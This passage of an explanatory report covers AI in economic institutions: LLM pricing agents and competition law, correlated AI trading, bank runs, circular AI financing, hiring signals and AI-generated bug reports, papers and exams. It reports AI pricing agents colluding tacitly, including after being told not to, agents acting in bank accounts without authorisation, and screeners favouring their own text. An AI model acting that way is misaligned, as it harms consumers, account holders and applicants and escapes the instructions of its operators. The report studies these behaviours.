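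This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal access to data, but hiding prices doesn't always restore competition. In one run, an agent of the first kind faced an agent that couldn't see its price. The second agent still made sales at high prices, so it raised its prices as its rival did and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Bichler and colleagues ran each mixed market only once, so the result of another run could differ.

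The experiments also show why sellers might replace older software with language models. Against four standard learning programs, agents of the second kind earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting programs that were still learning. Customers kept 72–84% of the gains. If the rival then bought an agent too, customers' share could rise to 95% or fall to 15%, depending on which setup both sellers used. Sellers would prefer the setup that leaves customers 15%, but nobody has tested whether they would reach that outcome when each chooses its setup separately.

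### What the law covers

In most countries, competition law prohibits agreements between competitors but not high prices. Clark and Ershov point out that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would usually break no rule, even if the software learns to collude. Lee adds that the seller whose agent raises prices may gain the least, which makes it harder to decide who should be liable.

Lawsuits have mostly concerned competitors that share a software supplier. Plaintiffs filed more than 20 suits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to coordinate. The US Justice Department also sued. Its proposed settlement would limit how the software can use competitors' private data, but doesn't establish that RealPage raised rents. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels' separate decisions to license the same pricing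 software didn't restrain trade.

Lawsuits filed in 2026 concern pricing at California petrol stations and at McDonald's. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims. The German study makes harm from petrol-pricing software plausible, but it can't show what happened at the California stations.

Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and has made lawsuits over such agreements harder to dismiss at an early stage. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords. RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech, and a court has blocked part of it. The ruling does not decide whether the software raises rents.

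Limits on private data could help in cases like RealPage's, but they would have made little difference to German petrol stations, because the law there made every station's prices public.

Sellers could also instruct their agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues tried this with two patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. But in *Institutional AI* (2026), where agents chose quantities instead of prices, telling them not to collude didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Few sellers would voluntarily keep an instruction that removed nearly all their profit, and regulators would struggle to check whether sellers had kept it.

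Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test algorithms in simulated markets before sellers use them and flag any that punish price cuts. Such a test would miss agents like Lee's, which kept prices high with little punishment. Testing an agent only against copies of itself could also mislead. The DeepSeek agents scored 0.24 when they competed only with each other, but 0.87 when two of their three rivals used Gemini.

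## Financial markets and the funding of AI

Trading software can do damage in minutes, because many investors trade with borrowed money and banks owe their customers cash on demand. Pricing software, by comparison, may take months to raise the price of petrol. Financial markets also fund new AI models, so their reaction to AI affects how quickly it develops.

### Why similar traders cause larger swings

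Suppose 100 traders each place one order a day for the same share, typically for about $10 million, some to buy and some to sell. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the orders cancel out. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's order. Let ρ be the correlation between any two traders, which is 0 if their orders are unrelated and 1 if they always do the same thing. The average of n orders then has the variance

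σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose also that other investors can absorb $500 million of net buying or selling a day without a large change in price. If orders follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Correlation between traders | Variance of the average, compared with one trader's | Typical net order | Days above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $100 million | Almost none |
| 0.05 | 6% | $244 million | 4% |
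| 0.2 | 21% | $456 million | 27% |
| 0.6 | 60% | $777 million | 52% |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.6 makes the swings about three times as large, even though no trader takes more risk. Adding traders barely reduces them, because a larger n shrinks only the second term in the formula.

These correlations are only illustrative, but there are reasons to expect AI to raise the real ones. In his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). A flaw in those models, or false information fed to them, could then disrupt a whole market. He added that few firms yet let generative AI trade on its own.

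Similar models caused losses across funds well before generative AI. Between 7 and 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer lost heavily while the stock market moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed a simple version of the funds' strategy, which lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. Khandani and Lo suggested that one fund had sold quickly to raise cash, which hurt other funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too. Similar data and methods had led the funds to similar positions, so they didn't need to share software for one fund's sales to hurt the others.

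### How forced selling feeds on itself

When funds have borrowed to buy shares, a fall in prices can force them to sell. Suppose funds own $5 of shares for every $1 of their own money, and their lenders allow no more than that. If shares fall by 1%, the funds lose 5% of their own money, so they have to reduce the value of their holdings by 5%. The fall in price has already reduced it by 1%, and they have to sell shares to make up the other 4%.

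Those sales push the price down again. If selling 4% of the funds' holdings lowers the price by 0.5%, an initial fall of 5% causes further falls of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, for a total of about 10%. If the same sales lower the price by 1% or more, the falls don't shrink from round to round. They continue until the funds run out of shares or someone else starts buying.

Low prices usually attract buyers, such as pension funds and other investors with little debt. This balancing loop takes time because those investors need hours or days to find out whether the bad news is real and to free up money. They can buy during every round of selling if it lasts a week, but if programs finish every round within minutes, the selling is over before these investors can buy, and each sale moves the price further because fewer buyers are present.

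### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of selling at this speed began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. US regulators published this sequence of events in 2010:

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company's program began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
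| 2:41 pm | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second, had bought about 3,300 contracts and began to sell them. The price fell 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 pm | Over the next 14 seconds, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The price fell another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. |

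The high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume without adding lasting buyers. According to the regulators, the fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The crash spread to individual shares, and a few briefly traded for a cent. Most prices had recovered by about 3:08.

In 2017 Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors used records of individual trades to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. These traders had always held small positions for short periods, which worked well on calm days but left them unable to absorb an unusually large sale. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse.

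Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to manipulating this market with orders he intended to cancel, which gave other traders' software a false picture of demand. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. His orders are an early example of the manipulated inputs that Barr warned about.

The crash is good evidence that trading programs can together overwhelm a market even when each one works as designed. It is weaker evidence about AI, because simple rules were enough to cause it and a program that understood what was happening might have stopped selling.

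### When software moves deposits

A deposit run can unfold in a similar way. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 billion. It has $15 billion in cash and $93 billion in loans and bonds, which would lose a fifth of their value in a hurried sale.

1. Customers' AI agents notice that the bank's shares have fallen, or that a rival pays more interest, and move money out.
2. The bank pays the first $15 billion from its cash.
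3. It then sells loans and bonds. Selling $40 billion of them brings in only $32 billion, and the $8 billion loss uses up the bank's capital.
4. Once withdrawals reach $47 billion, the bank has nothing to spare, and any further sale at a loss leaves it unable to repay everyone. All the remaining customers now have a reason to leave.

Before the third step, the bank could borrow from the central bank against its bonds instead of selling them, or it could look for a buyer. These balancing responses take hours or days, and regulators have often arranged rescues over a weekend.

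Bank runs had already become much faster without AI agents. In 2008 customers withdrew about $17 billion from the US bank Washington Mutual over nine days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, in one day on 9 March 2023, and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. Regulators closed the bank before it could pay. Many of its customers were start-ups with the same investors, so they heard the same advice at the same time.

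Barr, a Federal Reserve official, warned that AI agents could compress a bank run into minutes, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof of the customer's authorisation. Barr proposed safeguards that include checking that the customer has agreed to each specific action. That check would slow agents that move money routinely, but a frightened customer could approve a transfer in seconds.

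AI agents could change banking even if no bank fails. Deposits are a cheap and stable source of money for banks, partly because most customers don't bother to move them for a slightly higher rate. If agents moved deposits for them, customers would earn more interest, but banks would have to pay more for deposits and hold more cash, and would probably make fewer long-term loans. Deposit insurance, which covers up to $250,000 per customer at each US bank, removes the reason to panic, but insured customers could still earn more by moving their money.

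### Failures that happen together

Banks can also go offline together because they rely on the same suppliers. Suppose each of 100 banks is offline one day in 100. If they use separate systems, about one bank is offline on a typical day, and the others can handle most payments. If they all depend on one supplier, the average number of banks offline per day is the same, but nothing goes wrong for 99 days and then every bank stops at once.

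Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned on 31 August that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. But he called cyberattacks using the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern", according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

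Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report named AI as a significant risk. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated financing and a possible slowdown in AI earnings. The figure doesn't measure how likely any of these events is.

### What trading experiments have found

Experiments on herding are more reassuring than the warnings. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a trading game that other researchers had designed for people. In a simple version, a share turns out to be worth either $100 or nothing. Traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and has a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

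The price starts at $50. If the first two traders buy, it should rise to about $84, because two favourable hints make a value of $100 about 84% likely. A third trader with an unfavourable hint should estimate the value at $70 and sell, whereas buying because the first two did would be herding.

The language models relied more on their private hints than human players had, and herded less. But the researchers could get them to follow others by telling them to maximise profit in versions of the game where imitation was profitable.

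This result doesn't settle Barr's concern, because the game gives every trader a separate hint. Traders who use the same model to read the same news in effect share one hint, so their orders match even if nobody copies anyone. If each hint is wrong 30% of the time, a shared hint misleads all 100 traders that often, while the majority of 100 separate hints is almost never wrong. The near-identical agents in the traffic experiment had the same problem when they all took the same road.

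Trading programs may also learn to jointly limit their trades. Suppose two traders discover that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares and earns about $11,100, and the price rises by $6.67. If each buys only 2,500 shares, each earns $12,500 and the price rises by $5. Either could earn more by buying extra shares while the other does not, so limiting their purchases requires something like the tacit collusion between petrol stations.

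Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found this behaviour in simulated markets where trading programs used Q-learning, the method in Calvano's pricing experiments. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish rivals that traded too aggressively. When there was a lot, they stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses and never learned that it would have been profitable. The researchers call this second route "artificial stupidity", and it led to the same behaviour because all the programs made the same mistake.

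In both cases, prices reflected less of what the traders knew, so other investors traded at less accurate prices. As with the pricing experiments, results from simple programs in a simulated market can't show how often real firms collude in this way.

### Circuit breakers and a mix of models

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price change, which gives the balancing loop time to work. This is probably why a pause of only five seconds helped in 2010. The buyers still existed, but many had withdrawn because they didn't trust the prices. US exchanges have since introduced price limits for individual shares and pauses for the whole market after the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13%.

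A trading pause can't help if the bad news is true or if funds still have to repay their lenders when trading resumes. The prospect of a pause can also speed up selling when traders fear they won't get out in time. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. Three days later, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. On 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 pauses in individual US shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what funds were worth.

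Deposits are harder still, because a bank that stops withdrawals seems to confirm the rumour that it is in trouble.

Using different models reduces the correlation itself, but different brand names are poor evidence of different behaviour, because the models may have learned from much of the same data. Suppose the 100 traders in the first example divide equally among five models, with a correlation of 0.6 between traders using the same model and 0.05 between traders using different ones. The typical net order falls from $777 million to $405 million. If the models learned from much of the same data, so that the correlation between traders using different models is 0.4, it falls only to $666 million.

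Having firms use different models also doesn't prevent the selling that lenders require, because a fund that has exceeded its borrowing limit must sell assets no matter which model it uses. And a single firm has little reason to choose an unusual model to calm the market, since most of the benefit would go to others.

### The loop that pays for AI

Investors in AI companies can also act alike. When they expect large profits from AI, they pay more for the companies' shares and lend to them more readily. The companies spend the money on chips and data centres. The added computing power helps them build better models, which raise the profits investors expect.

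AI now strengthens this reinforcing loop by helping with AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably because of this help.

Investment in AI differs from an ordinary bubble because it changes what people are betting on. A higher share price helps an AI company pay for better models, whereas a higher gold price doesn't improve gold. An optimistic forecast can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. There may be one equilibrium with high expectations and heavy investment, and another in which cautious investors spend less, progress is slower, and they conclude that they were right.

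The weakest link is between better models and profits. Competition may force developers to cut prices, in which case most of the benefit goes to customers. Models could then keep improving while investors lose money.

In his 16 November speech *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026), European Central Bank vice-president Boris Vujčić discussed how companies are paying for the AI boom. He expects leading US technology companies to invest a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, by Bloomberg's count.

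Suppose half of a $5.5 trillion investment buys equipment that lasts five years, the other half buys buildings and power supplies that last 20, and investors want a return of 8% a year. The companies would need to earn about $970 billion a year from these assets, after paying for electricity and staff. If the equipment lasted only three years, they would need about $1.35 trillion a year. These figures treat all the investment as if it happened at once, and some of it may serve businesses other than AI, so they indicate only the scale.

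### Borrowing and circular deals

The large cloud and AI infrastructure companies once paid for most of their AI investment from profits, but they now borrow much more. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on Vujčić's speech, describes record debt issues by these companies this year. Private lenders and investment funds also supply a growing share of the money. The companies do some of their borrowing through separate entities, which keeps it off their own balance sheets and makes it hard to see who would bear the losses.

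Debt matters because it spreads losses beyond shareholders. Suppose a data centre cost $100 million and its value falls to $60 million. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $40 million and nobody has to sell anything. If they put in $20 million and borrowed the rest, they lose their $20 million and the lender can lose another $20 million. The lender may then have trouble repaying its own creditors.

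In a June 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Tobias Adrian asked whether the rapid rise in AI companies' valuations is a source of systemic risk. Past crashes suggest that the answer depends largely on borrowing. The dot-com crash of 2000 destroyed trillions of dollars of share value, yet the US recession that followed was mild. In 2008, losses on US mortgages set off a global crisis because banks and funds had borrowed heavily against those mortgages.

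Vujčić also warned about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker reports a profit of $6 billion. If investors expect the sales to continue and value the company at 25 times its yearly profit, its market value rises by $150 billion.

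No outside customer has yet paid for anything. The chipmaker has spent $4 billion making chips and owns a share of the AI developer. If the developer later earns enough from its own customers, the deal was a sensible way to finance a buyer short of cash, as aircraft makers often do. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a source of sales, and the $150 billion can disappear as well. The deals make both companies' success depend on the same forecast, so investments that look separate become more correlated.

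Barr compared the borrowing to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to new phone and internet companies so that they could buy more equipment. Demand grew more slowly than those companies had planned for, many of them went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders. Internet traffic did grow enormously, as forecast, but too late to save many of the companies that had borrowed on that forecast.

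### How the loop could reverse

Every link in the investment loop also works in reverse. If investors expect lower profits, share prices fall and lenders ask for higher interest. AI companies then order fewer chips, which lowers chipmakers' sales and the value of their investments in AI developers. With less computing power, models improve more slowly, and investors expect even lower profits.

The first disappointment might be poor earnings, a cheaper rival or even a persuasive story. Several companies' shares fell, for example, after Citrini Research published a scenario of AI-driven job losses. The fall would be worse because data centres take years to build, so companies that ordered them when expectations were high would still have to pay for them after demand had weakened.

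Vujčić expects investment funds to spread the losses. Many funds let customers withdraw money at short notice but own assets that take longer to sell. When prices fall, the first customers to leave get the best price, so all customers have a reason to leave quickly. He said this could cause "a surge in investment fund redemptions" and force funds to sell assets. The ECB wants withdrawal terms to match how quickly a fund can sell its assets, and it is considering limits on hedge funds' borrowing.

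The damage would spread beyond the United States. Colliander cites an ECB estimate that households in the euro area have about €440 billion invested in US technology shares. Government debt is also under pressure, and Vujčić warned that both problems could occur together. But he described European banks as profitable and well capitalised, which makes a repeat of 2008 less likely. The larger uncertainty is about private lenders and funds, because they disclose less and regulators have fewer tools to control them.

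Balancing loops could slow the boom before it ends in a crash. AI companies compete with governments for investors' money, which may push up interest rates and make marginal projects unprofitable. In the earlier calculation, a required return of 10% instead of 8% adds about $80 billion to the yearly earnings the companies need. A crash would leave cheap computing power behind, as the telecommunications crash left cheap fibre-optic cable for later internet companies. But chips go out of date much faster than cable, so new owners would have less time to benefit.

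How companies fund AI also affects which systems they build. A developer with loan payments due has more reason to release products early and to favor those that bring in money immediately. If funding became scarce, smaller developers would probably fail first. Banks and traders would then have fewer models to choose from, which could make their decisions more alike.

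## Hiring and other institutions that treat effort as evidence

An employer choosing between strangers has to judge them partly by their applications. Before chatbots, a cover letter written for a particular job suggested that the applicant understood the job and wanted it enough to spend time on the letter. Journals, courts, schools and software projects also treated effort as evidence, often without intending to. People can now use AI to produce similar letters, papers and reports with almost no effort.

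### How a letter can reveal ability

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that effort can carry information even if it produces nothing useful. His main example was education, but the argument applies to any costly signal. Such a signal is informative because only some kinds of sender find it worth the effort.

Suppose half of all applicants are worth $200 to an employer and the other half $100. Employers can't tell which applicants are which, and competition makes them pay each applicant's expected worth. Writing a tailored letter takes effort that a strong applicant values at $30 and a weak one at $120, because weak applicants find it harder to work out what the job needs.

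If employers pay $200 to people who send a letter and $100 to people who don't, strong applicants write one and net $170 after subtracting the value of their effort. A weak applicant would net only $80 by writing one, so weak applicants don't write and get $100. Employers are right that the letter writers are the strong applicants, and nobody gains by changing.

Now AI cuts the cost of a letter to $2 for everyone. Weak applicants start writing letters too, so employers can no longer use them to identify strong applicants, and they pay everyone the average of $150. Each applicant nets $148, which is $22 less than before for strong applicants and $48 more for weak ones.

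A less capable tool can leave applicants worse off on average. The middle rows of this table assume that it cuts both groups' costs by the same percentage:

| Letter's cost to strong applicants | Cost to weak applicants | Weak applicants who write | Pay with a letter | Strong applicants net | Weak applicants net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $120 | None | $200 | $170 | $100 |
| $20 | $80 | A quarter | $180 | $160 | $100 |
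| $12.50 | $50 | All | $150 | $137.50 | $100 |
| $2 | $2 | All | $150 | $148 | $148 |

In the third row, everyone works on a letter, but employers can't use the letters to tell strong applicants from weak ones. Applicants net $119 on average, compared with $135 at the start. Employers could ask for longer letters, so that writing one is again too much work for weak applicants. This stops working once a chatbot can write a letter of any length for $2, because a signal stays informative only if it costs weak applicants much more than strong ones.

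### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether letters worked this way on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short online jobs. Each application contains a price and a brief written proposal. The study covered the 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, advertised between January 2021 and July 2024.

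To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions, which counted double, covered signs of tailoring, such as clear evidence that the applicant had read the advertisement. The other four covered skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was almost identical to another by the same applicant. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a person's at least as closely as two people's grades matched each other.

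Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Although freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on the average proposal, those who spent longer got higher scores and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By 2024 scores varied more widely, but a score one standard deviation higher was worth only $15, and high scores no longer predicted a successful job. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these, proposals that took longer to write scored lower. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

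Other things were also changing in the market where those observations were made. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without proposals. Employers in the simulation could still see each applicant's price, reputation and country, but they hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

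Price competition explains part of this shift. Without proposals, employers relied more on price, and able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win by bidding low. Winning bids fell by 5%. Freelancers as a group ended up 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers gained slightly because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires.

The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless and that employers find no new way to judge applicants. In practice, proposals kept some of their value, and employers turned to other evidence.

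### Employers turn to reputation

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied how employers on the same website reacted to its AI tool. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a proposal for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after that date, and measured tailoring by how closely a proposal's wording matched the job advertisement.

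The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a callback, meaning that the employer starts a private chat with the applicant, fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. The tool therefore has an externality, because it makes employers trust proposals written without it less. However, some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe.

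Employers gave more weight to reputation scores, which summarise a freelancer's past work and reviews. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. This could create a reinforcing loop that shuts out newcomers, who can't earn reviews until someone hires them. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%, so more people now face that problem.

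Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs freelancers completed, or how much employers paid. They followed the market for only five months after the tool's launch, on a site where reviews are unusually easy to find, and couldn't directly measure the ability of the people hired. Both studies show that tailored letters lost much of their value, but the shift in hiring from strong to weak freelancers has so far appeared only in simulation.

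### When AI reads what AI wrote

Cui and colleagues cite a 45% rise in job applications on LinkedIn within a year. More applications give employers more reason to screen them with AI, but the AI may rate applications higher if it wrote them.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Each model then chose between its own version and the original. The major models chose their own version roughly 84–91% of the time, after adjustment for measurable differences in quality. The results were less consistent when a model compared its summary with another model's.

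In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17–63%. The size of the advantage today is uncertain because the study used models released before 2025 and real employers rarely compare two summaries of the same person.

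*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six open models on résumés that presented the same qualifications with different wording, structure and polish. Models that could identify stronger candidates still changed their decisions when only the presentation changed.

These preferences complete a reinforcing loop in which applicants use AI to write more applications, employers use AI to read them, and AI screeners favor applicants who used AI. If everyone used the employer's model, the advantage would disappear, but anyone who went back to writing without AI would be at a disadvantage. Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses, so their best guess is the most popular one, which makes it even more popular.

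### Bug reports

Maintainers of free software have faced a similar flood of security reports. Curl, a data-transfer program with roughly 30 billion installations, used to pay people who reported security flaws, and writing a convincing report once took considerable skill. A 1% chance of a $1,000 reward is worth $10, enough to justify five minutes with a chatbot but not two days of studying code. In 2025, fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability.

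Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. It also moved its reporting system to another website, but Stenberg soon called the move a mistake and reversed it.

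Then the bad reports nearly vanished. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, about the level before AI, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing, but AI tools were also improving quickly, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

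Better reports didn't reduce the work. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts. Stenberg's email *Daniel's week* (2026) describes a single day with 18 reports, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier. For each real flaw, maintainers have to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, which began to worry his wife.

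The curl project then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Since 26 October it has required people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. This shifts part of the burden to curl's users, because attackers can read the reports before a fixed version comes out.

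Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have been a problem too, because some are valuable. In September, a researcher using Anthropic's new scanning tool reported one of curl's worst flaws in years.

### Papers, court filings and exams

Scientific publishing has grown in a similar way. Scientists who began using language models to draft papers then produced 24–89% more, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it became a sign of a worse one. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025, though part of that rise is due to growing interest in the field.

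Research institutions have responded by limiting submissions. After one scientist submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health capped each person at six a year from September 2025. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a website for research papers, stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that hadn't already passed peer review. That rule saves moderators time but delays authors, especially those with little access to journals. Most of the remaining extra work falls to reviewers, some of whom now use AI as well. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for another AI conference, ICLR 2026.

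A list of relevant cases in a court filing used to suggest that someone had looked them up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions about filings with material invented by AI, such as fake cases. It grew from about 120 entries in May 2025 to more than 500 that November. The database includes only inventions that courts noticed, so it doesn't measure how many filings AI helped to write. Some judges now require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output, and many fine those who cite fake cases. Opposing lawyers and judges still have to look up every citation, and clients and taxpayers pay for that time.

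Schools and universities receive about as many essays as before, but an essay is now weaker evidence that the student can write one. In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, the share of British undergraduates who used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025. Many used it for help rather than to write the whole text, but markers can't reliably tell the difference. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams, markers missed 94% of them and on average gave them higher grades than real students' answers.

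Many teachers have gone back to handwritten exams in class. At the University of California, Berkeley, sales of exam booklets rose by 80% over two academic years. Supervised exams make cheating harder, but they disadvantage students who write slowly or struggle under pressure, and they can't test how well students research a subject over several weeks.

### Which signals last

A replacement for the letter will last only if strong candidates still find it much easier than weak ones when both have AI. Each of the main candidates has a different drawback:

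| Replacement | What AI can't easily provide | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work history | Satisfied past customers | Newcomers |
| Supervised test or interview | Help in the room | Employers, and candidates who live far away |
| Limit on applications | Extra attempts | People who need many attempts |
| Refundable deposit | Money to lose | People with little money |
| Paid trial | Weeks of good work | Employers |

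Limits on applications work because each application uses up a chance to apply elsewhere, even if it takes little time to write. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each new economist on the job market send a special expression of interest to only two employers. AI can improve the wording, but each candidate still gets only two. Freelancer.com also limits applications, but it sells larger allowances. At the time of Cui and colleagues' study, free members could send six a month and members paying $8.95 could send 100, so the limit partly measured willingness to pay.

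A deposit makes people consider whether their claim is true. Suppose a software project pays a reward R for a real bug and keeps a deposit d if the report is wrong. Sending a report pays only if its chance p of being right satisfies

p > d/(R + d)

With a $1,000 reward and a $50 deposit, the sender needs to be at least 5% sure. The deposit would deter someone whose guess has a 1% chance of being right, but not a serious researcher, if people trust the project to judge fairly. Fines for fake citations have a similar effect on lawyers.

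Work histories should remain useful evidence for longer than cover letters, because a good review normally requires a finished job. As AI does more of that work, a history will increasingly measure how well someone works with AI, which may be what the employer wants to know. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which would also give newcomers a way to get started. Unsupervised online tests and interviews are probably the weakest replacement for cover letters, since a candidate can read AI's answers from the screen.

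### Was the old equilibrium worth keeping?

In Spence's example, the letters added nothing to what anyone produced. They cost $15 per applicant on average and only determined who got paid more. Reducing that cost to $2 saves $13 per applicant, so the old equilibrium was better overall only if matching people to suitable jobs was worth more than $13 per applicant. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, matching was worth slightly more than the savings. Losing the signal reduced the combined gains of freelancers and employers by 1%, even after counting the time saved on writing.

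General polish seems to have been less useful to employers than tailoring. Galdin and Silbert found that employers on Freelancer.com paid more for tailored proposals but not for better grammar, tone or general evidence of experience. The earlier experiment in which software corrected jobseekers' writing supports this, because the corrections led to more hiring without making employers less satisfied. Judging people by their grammar had probably excluded some good workers, including many writing in a second language.

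The case for the old arrangement is much stronger in schools, where the effort of writing an essay is also how students learn.

The old equilibrium was worse for curl's users, because the flaws were already in the software and fewer people were finding them. But it protected the maintainers' time. Stenberg wants the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, though he doesn't expect them to.

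## Automation, lost wages and consumer demand

A company that replaces workers with AI stops paying their wages, so those workers have less to spend. Most of the spending they cut would have gone to other companies, so those lost sales have little effect on the company's decision to replace them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use a model to test whether companies would stop replacing workers in time if they all foresaw the lost sales.

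### Five firms with the same customers

Suppose five firms make the same product and divide its sales equally. Each job pays w = $100 a day, and AI can do it for $30, which saves s = $70. Laid-off workers replace a share η = 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ = 50% of their income on the product. Each automated job therefore reduces the five firms' total sales by

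ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 a day

The firm that automated the job loses $7 of this, and its four rivals lose the other $28.

Firms automate the easiest jobs first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs kα. If k is $100 a day, this cost rises from almost nothing for the first job to $100 a day for the last.

A firm continues until automating another job would add nothing to its profit. With N firms, that happens when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of ℓ:

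Each firm's own choice: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (70 − 7)/100 = 63%

Best for all five firms: α = (s − ℓ)/k = (70 − 35)/100 = 35%

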